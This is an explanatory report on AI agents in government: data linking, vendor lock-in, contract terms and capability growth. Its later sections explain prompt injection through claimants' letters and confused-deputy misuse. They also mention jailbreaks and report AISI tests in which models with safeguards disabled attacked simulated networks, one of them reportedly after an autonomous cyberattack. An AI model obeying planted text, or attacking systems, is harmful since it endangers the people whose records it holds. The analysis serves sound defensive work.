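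Under a separate policy, the Justice Department collected and shared voters' personal information. In *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026), Judge Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the policy unlawful in several respects in October 2026 and refused in November to suspend her decision during the government's appeal.

### A fraud label in the Netherlands

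When SAVE can't confirm someone's citizenship, a state can list that person as a "potential noncitizen" and then cancel their voter registration. An earlier case at the Dutch tax authority showed that such a label can spread far beyond the agency that applied it.

Until February 2020 the Dutch tax authority kept a list of possible fraudsters, known as FSV, with entries on about 270,000 people. Some were listed because of a tip or a suspicious return. Others were listed because another public body, such as the police, had asked the tax authority about them, so an inquiry from one agency became a ground for suspicion at another. The tax authority also passed information from the list to other public bodies.

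People on the list could face closer checks or lose the chance to arrange a debt settlement, and most had no idea why. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million. It found that the list had no legal basis and contained wrong and outdated entries, and that the tax authority had secured it poorly and kept entries for too long. How much the list harmed each person is less certain, because many were also under investigation for other reasons.

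Such a label does more damage when it is shared without its explanation. An official at the tax authority could, in principle, look up why someone was on the list and discount a weak reason. An official elsewhere who saw only "possible fraud" would have no way to judge the reason, and might not learn that the tax authority had later removed the entry.

### New questions without new databases

The agencies that rebuilt SAVE had to write software, sign an agreement and prepare privacy documents. Those documents later became evidence in court. AI agents could make much of that work unnecessary, which would also leave courts with less evidence.

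Suppose a benefits agent already has connectors to tax, housing and school records so that it can process claims. An official who wants to know which claimants might be living with an undeclared partner could add a sentence to the agent's instructions instead of building a new database. The agent could read each record where it is stored, compare them and return a list of names. No agency would have copied a file, and nothing would have obviously prompted anyone to publish a notice. Leaving records in place, as Estonia's data exchange does, limits what a thief can take from any one store. It does not limit what a permitted user can ask, and each new connector makes more questions possible.

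The list would also contain an inference that no agency had on record. The tax office has a man's address, the housing office has a woman's tenancy and the school has two emergency contacts for a child. The agent infers from these records that the man and woman live together as a couple. This could easily be wrong, since the man may be her brother or a former husband who still gets his post there.

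American law fits such inferences poorly. The Privacy Act lets people see and correct records that an agency retrieves by their name or number. If the conclusion exists only in the agent's working text, the woman may have nothing to request. The German ruling of 2023 fits better because it treats the analysis itself as an intrusion.

An agency can draw false conclusions from shared data even when every record is accurate and the sharing is lawful. From 2015, Australia's "robodebt" scheme compared people's benefit claims with their annual income from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, which the scheme often estimated by dividing the annual figure by 26. If somebody earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, this method gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no pay, and the system calculated that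 they had been overpaid. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people in this way and later had to refund or cancel them.

Agents could also make abuse easier to detect. A clerk with access to a whole file can read a neighbour's details out of curiosity, and the log may show only that the clerk opened the file. An agent's software can record the instruction it received, the exact question it then asked and the reply. This helps only if someone outside the office reads the log and knows which questions the office is allowed to ask.

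### Whether "yes" is a disclosure

A yes or no answer drawn from another department's records can decide a claim, even though an agency may argue that its agent never sees those records. Suppose an American housing benefit stops at an income of $30,000, and Maria writes on her form that she earned $28,000. The benefits agent sends her name and taxpayer number to the tax system to check whether her income exceeded $30,000. The tax system returns "yes", and the office refuses her claim.

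The reply is a disclosure under both the Privacy Act and the federal tax code, even though the office has not seen her tax return. The office learned something about her income from her tax record and acted on it. The Privacy Act counts any item of information about a person as part of a record and covers disclosure by "any means of communication". The tax code defines disclosure as making tax information known in any manner whatever.

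Answering "no" would also disclose information, because it would confirm that Maria's income was at or below the limit, which the office previously had only her word for. The D.C. Circuit made this point about SAVE, where a state supplies a Social Security number and the Social Security Administration reports whether it is correct. An agency in a position to know can reveal information just by confirming it, because its answer removes doubt. The judges compared this with intelligence agencies' refusal to confirm or deny that certain records exist, since either answer could reveal something. They did not make a final ruling on the question.

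Judge Katsas thought the comparison far-fetched. He argued that in SAVE the state sends identifying details to DHS and gets back only the person's citizenship or immigration status, which the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule does not protect. This is a serious objection for SAVE, but the benefits agency cannot rely on it. The agency also sends Maria's name and number to the tax system, but it gets back her income, which tax confidentiality does protect.

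A disclosure can still be lawful. Congress has authorised the tax service to give income information to agencies that run certain benefits, and a yes-or-no answer reveals much less than a full return. This may well be the best arrangement for Maria, since no clerk learns who employs her or what she gave to charity. The agency should call the reply a small disclosure and name the law that permits it, rather than claim that it disclosed nothing.

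The disclosure stays small only if someone sets the question in advance. If the agent can choose the figure, it can ask whether Maria earned at least $32,768, then at least $16,384 or $49,152 depending on the reply, and so on, halving the range each time. Sixteen replies would find any whole-dollar income below $65,536, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. A rule limiting the tax system to yes-or-no answers would therefore protect very little if it didn't also limit the number and wording of the questions.

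The connection may also pass along more than the final answer. If a state submits only the last four digits of a Social Security number and the records match, the Social Security Administration sends DHS all nine. DHS also keeps a record of each SAVE query for ten years. On a shared AI platform, Maria's "yes" could remain in a log or an agent's memory, where another department's agent might find it and use it in a different decision.

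### What linking records achieves

Those who want to link agencies' records have good reasons. The GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Agencies that can't check each other's records will pay people who have died and pay some others twice for the same need.

The estimate doesn't show how much this linking would save. Its range is very wide, and some frauds, such as false invoices from real companies, would not appear in a comparison of personal records. A narrower link provides better evidence. Congress gave the US Treasury temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths, and the Treasury reported that it prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments in the first five months. That is tiny compared with the GAO's figure, but it comes from actual payments, and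 the Treasury needed to know little more than whether a person was dead.

Linking also saves people from proving the same fact repeatedly. Before 2025, SAVE needed an immigration number, which state officials often didn't have and people born in the United States don't have. Five states sued because SAVE could not properly answer most of their queries. Sauer says that the new version processed more than a million requests a day and can often answer within seconds, for benefits as well as for voting. Those figures show that agencies wanted the service and that it was fast, but not how many people it spared from finding a birth certificate, or how that number compares with the number who, like Nel, had to prove their citizenship because of it.

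The best argument for linking agencies' records may be that it can help people who never apply. Many who qualify for help don't know about it, can't manage the forms or are ashamed to ask. Portugal offers poorer households a discount on electricity, which they once had to request. In 2016 the government began to identify them automatically by comparing energy customers with tax and social security records, and the number of households with the discount rose from roughly 150,000 to more than 700,000. Portugal had also widened eligibility not long before, so automation may not explain the whole increase, but it probably explains much of it.

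Errors matter less in a scheme like Portugal's than in SAVE or robodebt. If the match wrongly includes a household, the public pays for a small discount. If it misses one, the household can still apply, as before. In SAVE and robodebt, a wrong match left the individual to find documents and answer a letter in time. Taking something away from people can therefore require better data than offering them money.

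The Treasury and Portugal each used a link that had a stated purpose and covered a few specified facts. Neither needed an agent that could ask any department anything. A government that wants broader access for its agents would have to show what the additional questions would achieve, and there is much less evidence on that.

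## Vendor lock-in

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would be so expensive or disruptive that the customer stays on worse terms. Its severity depends on the switching cost, which is everything the customer must spend, redo or lose to move to another supplier. For a government, this may include rebuilding every connector that lets an AI agent read another department's records.

A department may keep renewing a contract because it likes the product or because it is locked in. The reason becomes clear only when the terms get worse, whether through a higher price, slower support, weaker privacy promises or a new model that handles the department's cases badly.

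### What it costs to leave

Suppose a department with 40,000 employees pays $18 million a year for an AI platform and has built 110 automated workflows on it. A rival offers the same service at the same price. The figures in the table are invented.

| Part of the switching cost | What the department has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting data and logs | Copy out files, case histories and records of what agents did, and convert them | $3 million |
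| Rebuilding prompts, connectors and tests | Redo 110 workflows at $100,000 each | $11 million |
| Retraining staff | Two hours for each of 40,000 employees at $50 an hour | $4 million |
| New security approval | Document, test and authorise the new system | $3 million |
| Running two systems in parallel | Pay a second supplier for six months at $18 million a year | $9 million |
| Total | | $30 million |

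Files are usually easy to export, but logs are harder because each supplier records its agents' actions in its own way. Many platforms also index the customer's documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software find passages by meaning. A different embedding model produces different numbers for the same passage, so a new supplier usually has to rebuild the index.

An office can copy a prompt to a new model in seconds, but staff may have spent months adjusting its wording to suit the old one. If the office decides 2,000 cases a day and the two models give the same result on 98% of them under the same prompt, 40 cases a day will come out differently. Somebody has to work out which result was right, and the office may have to explain why two people in the same circumstances got different answers a month apart.

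For that comparison, the department needs past cases with known answers, stored where it can still reach them. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its Evals dashboard, a tool for running such tests, for 30 November 2026. Anthropic had planned to retire one of its Sonnet models on the same day. A customer that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests and change models at the same time.

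Even a department that never changes supplier has to do some of the work of switching, because suppliers retire their models. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice of the Sonnet model's retirement. Since the department has to test its workflows on the successor anyway, testing a rival's model as well adds fairly little work, and a retirement date is probably one of the easier times to switch.

Now suppose the department's contract is up for a three-year renewal. Moving to the rival would cost $54 million for the service and $30 million for the move, or $84 million in all. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $28 million a year, $10 million more than the rival, before switching would save the department money.

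The highest annual premium a supplier can charge is the switching cost divided by the number of years over which the customer can spread it (ignoring interest). If switching costs $30 million, the limit is $6 million a year over five years, but $30 million for a department that can plan only one year ahead, so annual budgets make lock-in worse. A rival can lower the limit by paying for part of the move. If it offers $12 million of free technical help, the department has to find only $18 million, and the limit over three years falls from $10 million to $6 million a year.

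A supplier won't always charge as much as the customer's switching cost would allow, because it has to guess that cost and other customers will notice how it treats this one.

The same arithmetic helps explain very low opening prices. A supplier that expects to collect an extra $30 million later can afford to cut its opening price by almost that much, and competition may force it to. Economists call this bargain-then-rip-off pricing. If suppliers compete hard enough for new customers, the early discount roughly offsets the later premium and the customer loses little overall.

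This defence of cheap introductory offers is fair, but it assumes that the buyer considers the cost of the whole contract. In government, the officials who announce this year's saving have often moved on by the time the price rises. A nearly free year can also raise the switching cost, because staff build workflows that they would not have built at full price.

### From $1 to renewal

In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that agencies in all three branches of the US government could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for up to a year for $1 per agency. The offer included technical help with building Claude into their work. OpenAI also offered ChatGPT to agencies for $1.

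Three popular AI deals were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). OpenAI replaced its $1 price with discounted, usage-based prices until the end of 2028. Anthropic extended its offer to 31 October and has since agreed new discounts with GSA.

*GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) describes OpenAI's new discount as "token-based". A token is a short piece of text, so an agency pays for the amount of text its staff and software send to the model and get back. The old flat fee stayed the same however much an agency used the tool, but the bill now grows as the agency comes to depend on it. AI agents make the bill grow faster than chat does, because an agent that takes twenty steps on a case runs the model about twenty times.

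A discount that lasts more than two years gives agencies time to compare suppliers, and the end of a promotion does not by itself show that it was a trap. But there is a worrying precedent. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the AI offers with one that Microsoft made after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to help the government improve its security, and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. When the free period ended, agencies had to pay for the upgrade or replace tools they had already installed, although they had better security in the meantime.

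The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, twelve days before the $1 offer ended, it announced plans to buy Claude from Anthropic without open competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

HHS described the purchase as "a limited continuity of services award" to keep Claude running while it prepares a competition for a longer agreement with several suppliers. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summaries, data-analysis workflows, access to applications and administrative controls. It said the capability was "specific to one provider" because Claude is Anthropic's own model family and the department needed to continue its existing Claude deployment.

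The last reason is circular. Only Anthropic makes Claude, so a department that defines its need as more Claude rules out every other company in advance, even though others sell tools for chat, drafting and summaries. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice appears to be an admission of dependence. She said that if switching is too troublesome or expensive, the department negotiated poorly despite all the warnings.

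A more sympathetic reading is that the department wanted to avoid leaving staff without a tool they used. Competitions for agreements of this kind take months, and the cheap offer had a fixed end date, so staff would have lost Claude after the offer ended and before the competition finished. If so, the department's own purchasing timetable contributed as much to the lock-in as anything about Claude, and the department could have avoided the problem by starting the competition when it rolled Claude out. The reasons that FedScoop quotes from the notice do not include an estimate of what a move would cost, although the department had briefly had to manage without Claude earlier in the year.

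### The removal of Claude from US agencies

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company only wanted to keep safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the department. On 27 February he ordered all federal agencies, including those with no part in the dispute, to stop using Anthropic's technology.

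The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, the government's main list of commercial products at pre-negotiated prices. Agencies had six months to remove its tools from their systems, but several stopped using them at once. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* collects their accounts.

About 100 Treasury engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code, and a department spokesman said that their move to alternatives "has proceeded easily". They switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing xAI's Grok. The Office of Personnel Management had only been testing Claude for drafting, summaries and decision support, and expected no effect on its work. The International Trade Administration, which had planned to automate research reports with Claude, said it no longer used the model.

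An order forced the State Department to remove Claude from StateChat, an internal chatbot that thousands of staff use for drafting, summaries and translation. StateChat already ran on several models, and a person with direct knowledge of the system said the order showed that this was the right choice.

NASA was testing one Claude chatbot at its Goddard centre and planned another at Langley for sensitive but unclassified information. It wasn't clear that NASA had another model ready for either. The agency said only that it was reviewing its AI systems and would meet the six-month deadline.

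HHS turned off its staff's access to Claude within days. It told its divisions' technology chiefs to identify which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, but not to change anything yet. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini.

On 26 March, 27 days after the order, a federal court in California paused it with a preliminary injunction. GSA then withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's models to its internal chat tool, its services for other agencies and the schedule.

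However, the D.C. Circuit later backed the Defense Department's own removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The court relied on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude suppliers they consider a security risk. A civilian agency can therefore buy Claude while the Pentagon excludes it. Law360 suggests that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the department, so the dependence is evidently mutual.

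### Swapping a model and moving an agent

The removal is good evidence that a government can change the model behind a chatbot or coding assistant in days, and that using a supplier's model does not always create lock-in. Coding assistants are especially easy to replace, because the department keeps its code whichever assistant helped to write it, and engineers can run the code to see whether it works.

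Treasury's account still deserves some caution. It came within days of the order, from a spokesman for a secretary who had publicly announced the department would drop Anthropic. It included no figures on how much work the engineers got done before and after. The agencies that could answer reporters quickly may also have had the least to move.

A department can be free to change one layer of its AI platform and still depend on another. The State Department's StateChat, for example, uses software from Palantir. Removing Claude meant dropping one of several models, but an order to remove Palantir would have affected the system that connects those models to staff. The same is true of any platform that offers a choice of models, including USAi. An agency that builds its workflows on GSA's API can change models fairly easily, but it would have to redo the connection if it left GSA, which now charges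 for USAi.

The order also exposed how little agencies had recorded about their use of Claude. About half of the 20 agency inventories that FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but Treasury's did not, despite its 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to review possible cyber incidents through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. A department that uses Claude indirectly like this has no contract with Anthropic to end and may not know that it has anything to replace.

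We can learn much less from the removal about agents deeply embedded in an agency's work. Most of the uses FedScoop described were chat, drafting, summaries and coding, where a person normally reads the output. Replacing an agent that updates benefit records across three departments would mean testing its decisions, repeating the security approval and checking every write permission. The injunction also came about five months before the deadline, so agencies may never have attempted the hardest removals.

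Cloud computing is perhaps a better guide to what moving such agents would be like. In 2025 Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year. Some of the rest were no doubt satisfied, but prices and services change constantly, so it is unlikely that all of them always had the best supplier for their needs.

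Agents might be easier to move between vendors than cloud systems. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connectors that OpenAI and Google later adopted. A connector built to that standard should work with another company's model without a complete rewrite. AI coding tools can also do some of the rebuilding. If they halved the $11 million for prompts, connectors and tests in the earlier example, the switching cost would fall to $24.5 million and the highest premium to about $8.2 million a year. Most of the remaining cost is for retraining, approval and parallel running, which depend more on people and time than on code.

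### When export controls cut off a model

A supplier can also become unavailable when neither side wants to end the contract. In June 2026, US export controls interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of what was then Anthropic's most capable model. Edwards (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, so the interruption lasted about three weeks at most.

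The concern was that people could use the models for cyberattacks. Outside reports had described jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic responded with updated classifiers, programs that detect and block such requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

American customers also lost access, but a few days before the general restoration, the US government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because work to restore those routes was still under way when Anthropic reopened its own services.

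For a foreign ministry or tax office, the episode shows that a contract with an American company does not guarantee supply. Suppose a European tax office had moved its fraud checks to Fable 5 in the first week the model was on sale. The contract would probably have excused Anthropic from providing the service, since suppliers usually aren't liable for obeying their own government. The tax office would have had no say in the decision, and the order in which access was restored suggests it could not have expected priority.

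A second American supplier would have helped in this case, because the controls applied to particular models, but a broader American restriction could affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at once. A foreign government that uses all three would still depend on one country, just as it would depend on one cloud host if they shared it. Local data centres don't remove that dependency. The UAE, for example, has sovereign clouds inside its borders, which can protect its data from foreign access, but running an American model there may still require American permission.

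An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gives firmer protection because nobody can easily withdraw a copy that a government already has. But the government then has to run and secure the model itself, and it may never get later versions. A cheaper precaution, which would have been enough in June 2026, is to keep an older model tested and ready.

One short interruption should not be given too much weight. It affected very new models, which few public services can have depended on, and the United States ended it within weeks. But a ministry could not have known at the start how long it would last, and a longer interruption might affect agents that had been running for years.

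The United States protects itself against similar dependence. In its 2025 guidance on buying AI (memo M-25-22), OMB tells agencies to favour AI made in America. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of its AI contract clause, cited the memo in defining "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Most governments cannot adopt an equivalent rule without giving up the most capable models.

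### What American contracts now require

To reduce lock-in, M-25-22 tells agencies to write contracts that let them move their data and models, require the supplier to pass on knowledge, and make prices clear. It also forbids suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The memo leaves the exact contract wording to the agencies.

GSA has put such wording in clause 552.239-7001, which has been mandatory in its new AI contracts since 19 October 2026. The law firm Bradley (2026) expected other agencies to follow, because M-25-22 directs all of them to set similar requirements. The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides the supplier's standard terms where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA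 Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

GSA's first draft gave the government ownership of whatever a supplier built for it under the contract. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains that this included fine-tuned models (general models with extra training for the agency's work), configurations and workflows. The supplier kept the base model. The final clause also protects the supplier's "background data", meaning material from before the contract or that the supplier developed independently of it.

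At the end of a contract, the supplier must permanently delete government data and everything it built for the government, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Zava quotes the list of what must be deleted, which includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". An agency that is leaving therefore needs to take copies before the deletion. Even then, a fine-tuned model may be useless elsewhere if it works only on top of a base model that the old supplier owns.

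The first draft of GSA's AI procurement clause required "open and standard" data formats and APIs to prevent lock-in, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. When GSA revised the clause in June, BSA, a software industry group, asked it to change the rules on portability and on notice of model changes. It is unclear how much of the portability requirement survived in the final version, but M-25-22 still calls on agencies to ask for portability.

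One of the final clause's two rules on model changes requires the supplier to tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's accuracy or safeguards, or makes its output more biased. Zava notes that the seven days begin when the supplier identifies the change, so the agency may already have been using the altered model for some time.

When a model is retired or replaced, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side. The overlap should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The department in the earlier example would have to test almost four of its 110 workflows every day to finish in 30 days. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the new model when it becomes available.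 A department that buys Claude through a reseller could easily be in this position.

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it. For agents, the supplier must also provide a summary of the recorded intermediate steps and the models and sources the system used. These may be the most useful terms for a department that wants to leave, because it could run old cases through a rival's system and compare the results step by step, but they cover only what the system records.

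Under the clause, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time" (quoted in Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The wider right lets an agency stop using a misbehaving model immediately, but it is little use to an agency with no alternative. An administration could also use this right against a supplier it has quarrelled with.

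Protection against exit costs is weaker. If the government ends a contract because the supplier fails to perform, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. For a yearly order of $18 million, the cap is $4.5 million, but moving would cost the department $30 million. On a $1 order, the cap would have been 25 cents. A department that leaves because the price has risen gets nothing under this provision.

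Suppliers have an argument for a cap. Without one, a single failed government order could ruin a small company, and the only bidders left might be the largest firms. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of GSA's changes but warned that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the public market, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Fewer bidders would leave every agency with worse alternatives, when a rule against lock-in should improve them.

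The clause also covers only contracts that GSA awards, so a department that buys AI under its own contract has to add similar terms itself. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets GSA's contracting officers choose whether to add new terms to existing contracts, but requires them to offer the supplier "appropriate consideration" in return. A locked-in agency is in a weak position to negotiate this because the supplier knows the agency can't easily leave.

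The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar services some exit rights that they would otherwise have to negotiate. They can switch with no more than two months' notice, and the transition must normally take no more than 30 days. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch itself. This should help most with the cost of getting data out. In the example of the department with 110 workflows, exporting data and logs accounts for $3 million of the $30 million, and the department would still have to pay for rebuilding, retraining, approval and parallel running.

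## Capability accretion

A department that keeps the same AI supplier for three years will probably have a very different product by the end. Capability accretion is growth in what a platform can do, through new models, connectors, memory or permissions, without a new decision about the platform as a whole. Each addition may be lawful, useful and properly approved, but officials assess it by itself and have not reviewed the whole system since the start.

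Capability accretion changes what a system can do even if its purpose stays the same, unlike scope creep, which changes the purpose. Suppose a housing office approves an agent to "help process claims". In the first year the agent summarises letters. Two years later it reads bank statements, compares claimants with one another and stops payments. Its purpose is still to help process claims, but the office's original review covered a tool that could only summarise.

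### How a platform gains abilities

The change staff are least likely to notice is a stronger model behind the same interface. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for US government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorised. One of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. A stronger model can do more with an old permission. If an office lets an agent run small programs to add up spreadsheets, a weak model may manage a few lines of working code, while its successor may write a program that changes 10,000 records overnight.

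New connectors are easier to notice because somebody has to set them up. Even a read-only connector can matter a great deal. One that opens a public mailbox, for example, exposes the agent to text from anyone who writes in.

Lasting memory lets an agent use information from one task in a later one. The software saves notes and adds them to the model's input when they seem relevant, so a claimant may not have to explain her circumstances twice. The notes also become a store of personal records that no agency planned. If the tax office disconnects its system in June, the agent may still have income figures it saved in May. A wrong note can affect every later decision about the same person.

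Permissions can also combine. An agent that can read one agency's records and act in another's systems can do things that neither agency's own agent could, even if nobody has granted a new permission.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose ten agencies each have five datasets that an agent can read and three actions it can take, such as sending a letter, changing a record or stopping a payment. If every agency runs its own agent, each agent can pair any of its five datasets with any of its three actions, which makes 15 pairings per agent and 150 in total. One shared agent with all their permissions can read 50 datasets and take 30 actions, so it can make 1,500 pairings. The additional 1,350 pairings all combine one agency's data with another agency's action.

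The gap widens as more agencies join. An eleventh agency would add 15 pairings if it ran its own agent, but 315 if it joined the shared one.

Some of the new pairings of data access and action are the reason for sharing an agent, such as reading the register of deaths and stopping a pension. Many make no sense, such as reading fishing licences and changing a child's school. A few are alarming, such as reading medical records and suspending a driving licence.

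Suppose ten agencies share an agent that can read 50 datasets and take 30 write actions, which makes 1,500 possible pairings of a dataset with an action. Nobody who signs an approval has to review all of them. If the transport agency lets the agent read one more dataset, its official checks that the connection is secure and that transport staff need the data. But the new dataset creates 30 more pairings, and 27 of them use actions that belong to the other nine agencies, whose officials don't have to approve anything. If one of those agencies later adds a write action, it creates another 51 pairings, mostly with data whose owners gave their approval before the action existed.

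One reviewer could still check all 1,500 pairings in about six weeks, at ten minutes each. However, agents often read several things before they act. If an agent reads two datasets and then takes one action, the ten separate agents have 300 possible combinations and the shared agent has 36,750. Checking the shared agent's combinations would take the same reviewer about three years.

These counts measure what could happen, not how likely it is. They also hold only if the shared agent has its own credential, valid in every agency. If the agent instead uses the credential of the employee who started it, a housing clerk's agent can do only what the clerk can do, and most of the pairings are no longer possible. An agent that runs overnight without an employee needs its own credential.

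### Confused deputies and text from strangers

An agent with wider permissions than the person instructing it can become what programmers call a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded statistics on its own use and where the company kept its billing records. A user with no right to change those records asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrote the file because the computer checked the compiler's permission but not the user's.

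A shared government agent could repeat this mistake in more places. If a housing clerk asks it to correct a claimant's address "everywhere", and the agent can write to the electoral register, it may change the address there too, although the clerk has no authority over the register.

In prompt injection, someone outside the government plants instructions in text that the agent reads in the course of its work, such as a letter, web page or attachment. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a claimant's letter as if it were an order from the office. Developers train models to ignore such sentences and add filters to catch them, which helps but does not guarantee protection. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally firm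 separation.

Security specialists therefore have a rule of thumb that no single agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send or act. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", popularised a version of it in 2025. Any two of these are much safer than all three. An agent that reads private files and strangers' letters but can't send or change anything can at worst mislead the person who reads its output. If an agent reads private files and makes payments but sees only text that the agency wrote, strangers can't instruct it.

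The rule is hard for governments to follow because ordinary casework needs all three capabilities. A benefits agent has to read a claimant's letter, look up her file and pay her. An agent can also acquire all three gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose it gets access to claimants' files in January, a connector to the public inbox in April and permission to send letters in September. The official who approves the September change sees a request to send letters, which the office has always done, and may not notice that the agent will now have all three.

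### What American security rules check

US rules for changing approved cloud services are less strict about a new model than about a new kind of access to data. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into the types in the table. Some suppliers have used these rules since July 2026, and the rest must adopt them during 2027.

| Type of change | Example | What the supplier must do |
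|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary fixes, or refreshing the tokens that let programs connect | Nothing |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without sending federal data to a new service | Tell agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | Tell agencies at least 30 business days before starting, and again at least 10 before |
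| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security level | Get a new assessment |

An agency may use a new model for two weeks before the supplier has to disclose it, unless the agency's contract requires earlier notice. Even for a transformative change, the supplier must give notice but does not normally need permission.

The supplier also decides how to classify each change, although it must keep records of its reasoning that FedRAMP can inspect. FedRAMP expected the vast majority of significant changes to be adaptive in its May 2025 draft guidance, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*. A much stronger model could arguably count as transformative, because one test for that type is whether the change alters the service's risk profile. But adding a model is a listed example of an adaptive change, so a supplier could defend either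 classification.

FedRAMP's reason for this design, given in *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, is that an authorisation already includes authority to make most changes that are in customers' interest. Otherwise, security fixes and better software would have to wait for approval. The risk remains, though. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, agency officials who authorise a service are expected to allow for the chance that its supplier will change it, but it is hard to see how an official could do that for a model that doesn't exist yet.

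These rules cover changes the supplier makes. An agency that connects its payment ledger to an approved service has changed its own system, so its own official must decide whether the change is significant. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* quotes the federal standard, which is whether a change is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". A new connector that can write to the ledger could well meet that standard. But "a system" means that agency's system, so an official can apply the standard correctly without considering what the other nine agencies have done.

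USAi differs again because one agency runs it for others. FedRAMP plans to pilot a separate certification for such services starting in 2027, according to Comply Defense's *FedRAMP Class G*. The people writing its rules could still require a review of the combinations.

### From 3 attempts in 10 to every run

Two weeks' notice after the event matters more when a new model is much better than the last, as some have been in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

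By November two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. US agencies had received the GPT-5.6 family of models in August.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he and his colleagues had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

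The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results don't show how the public versions would perform. The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security staff on duty, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A configuration error also let the models reach some internal resources outside the intended boundary, though neither model obtained login credentials. The testers had told the models to attack, and nothing in the results suggests that an agent processing housing claims would try to break into the tax office.

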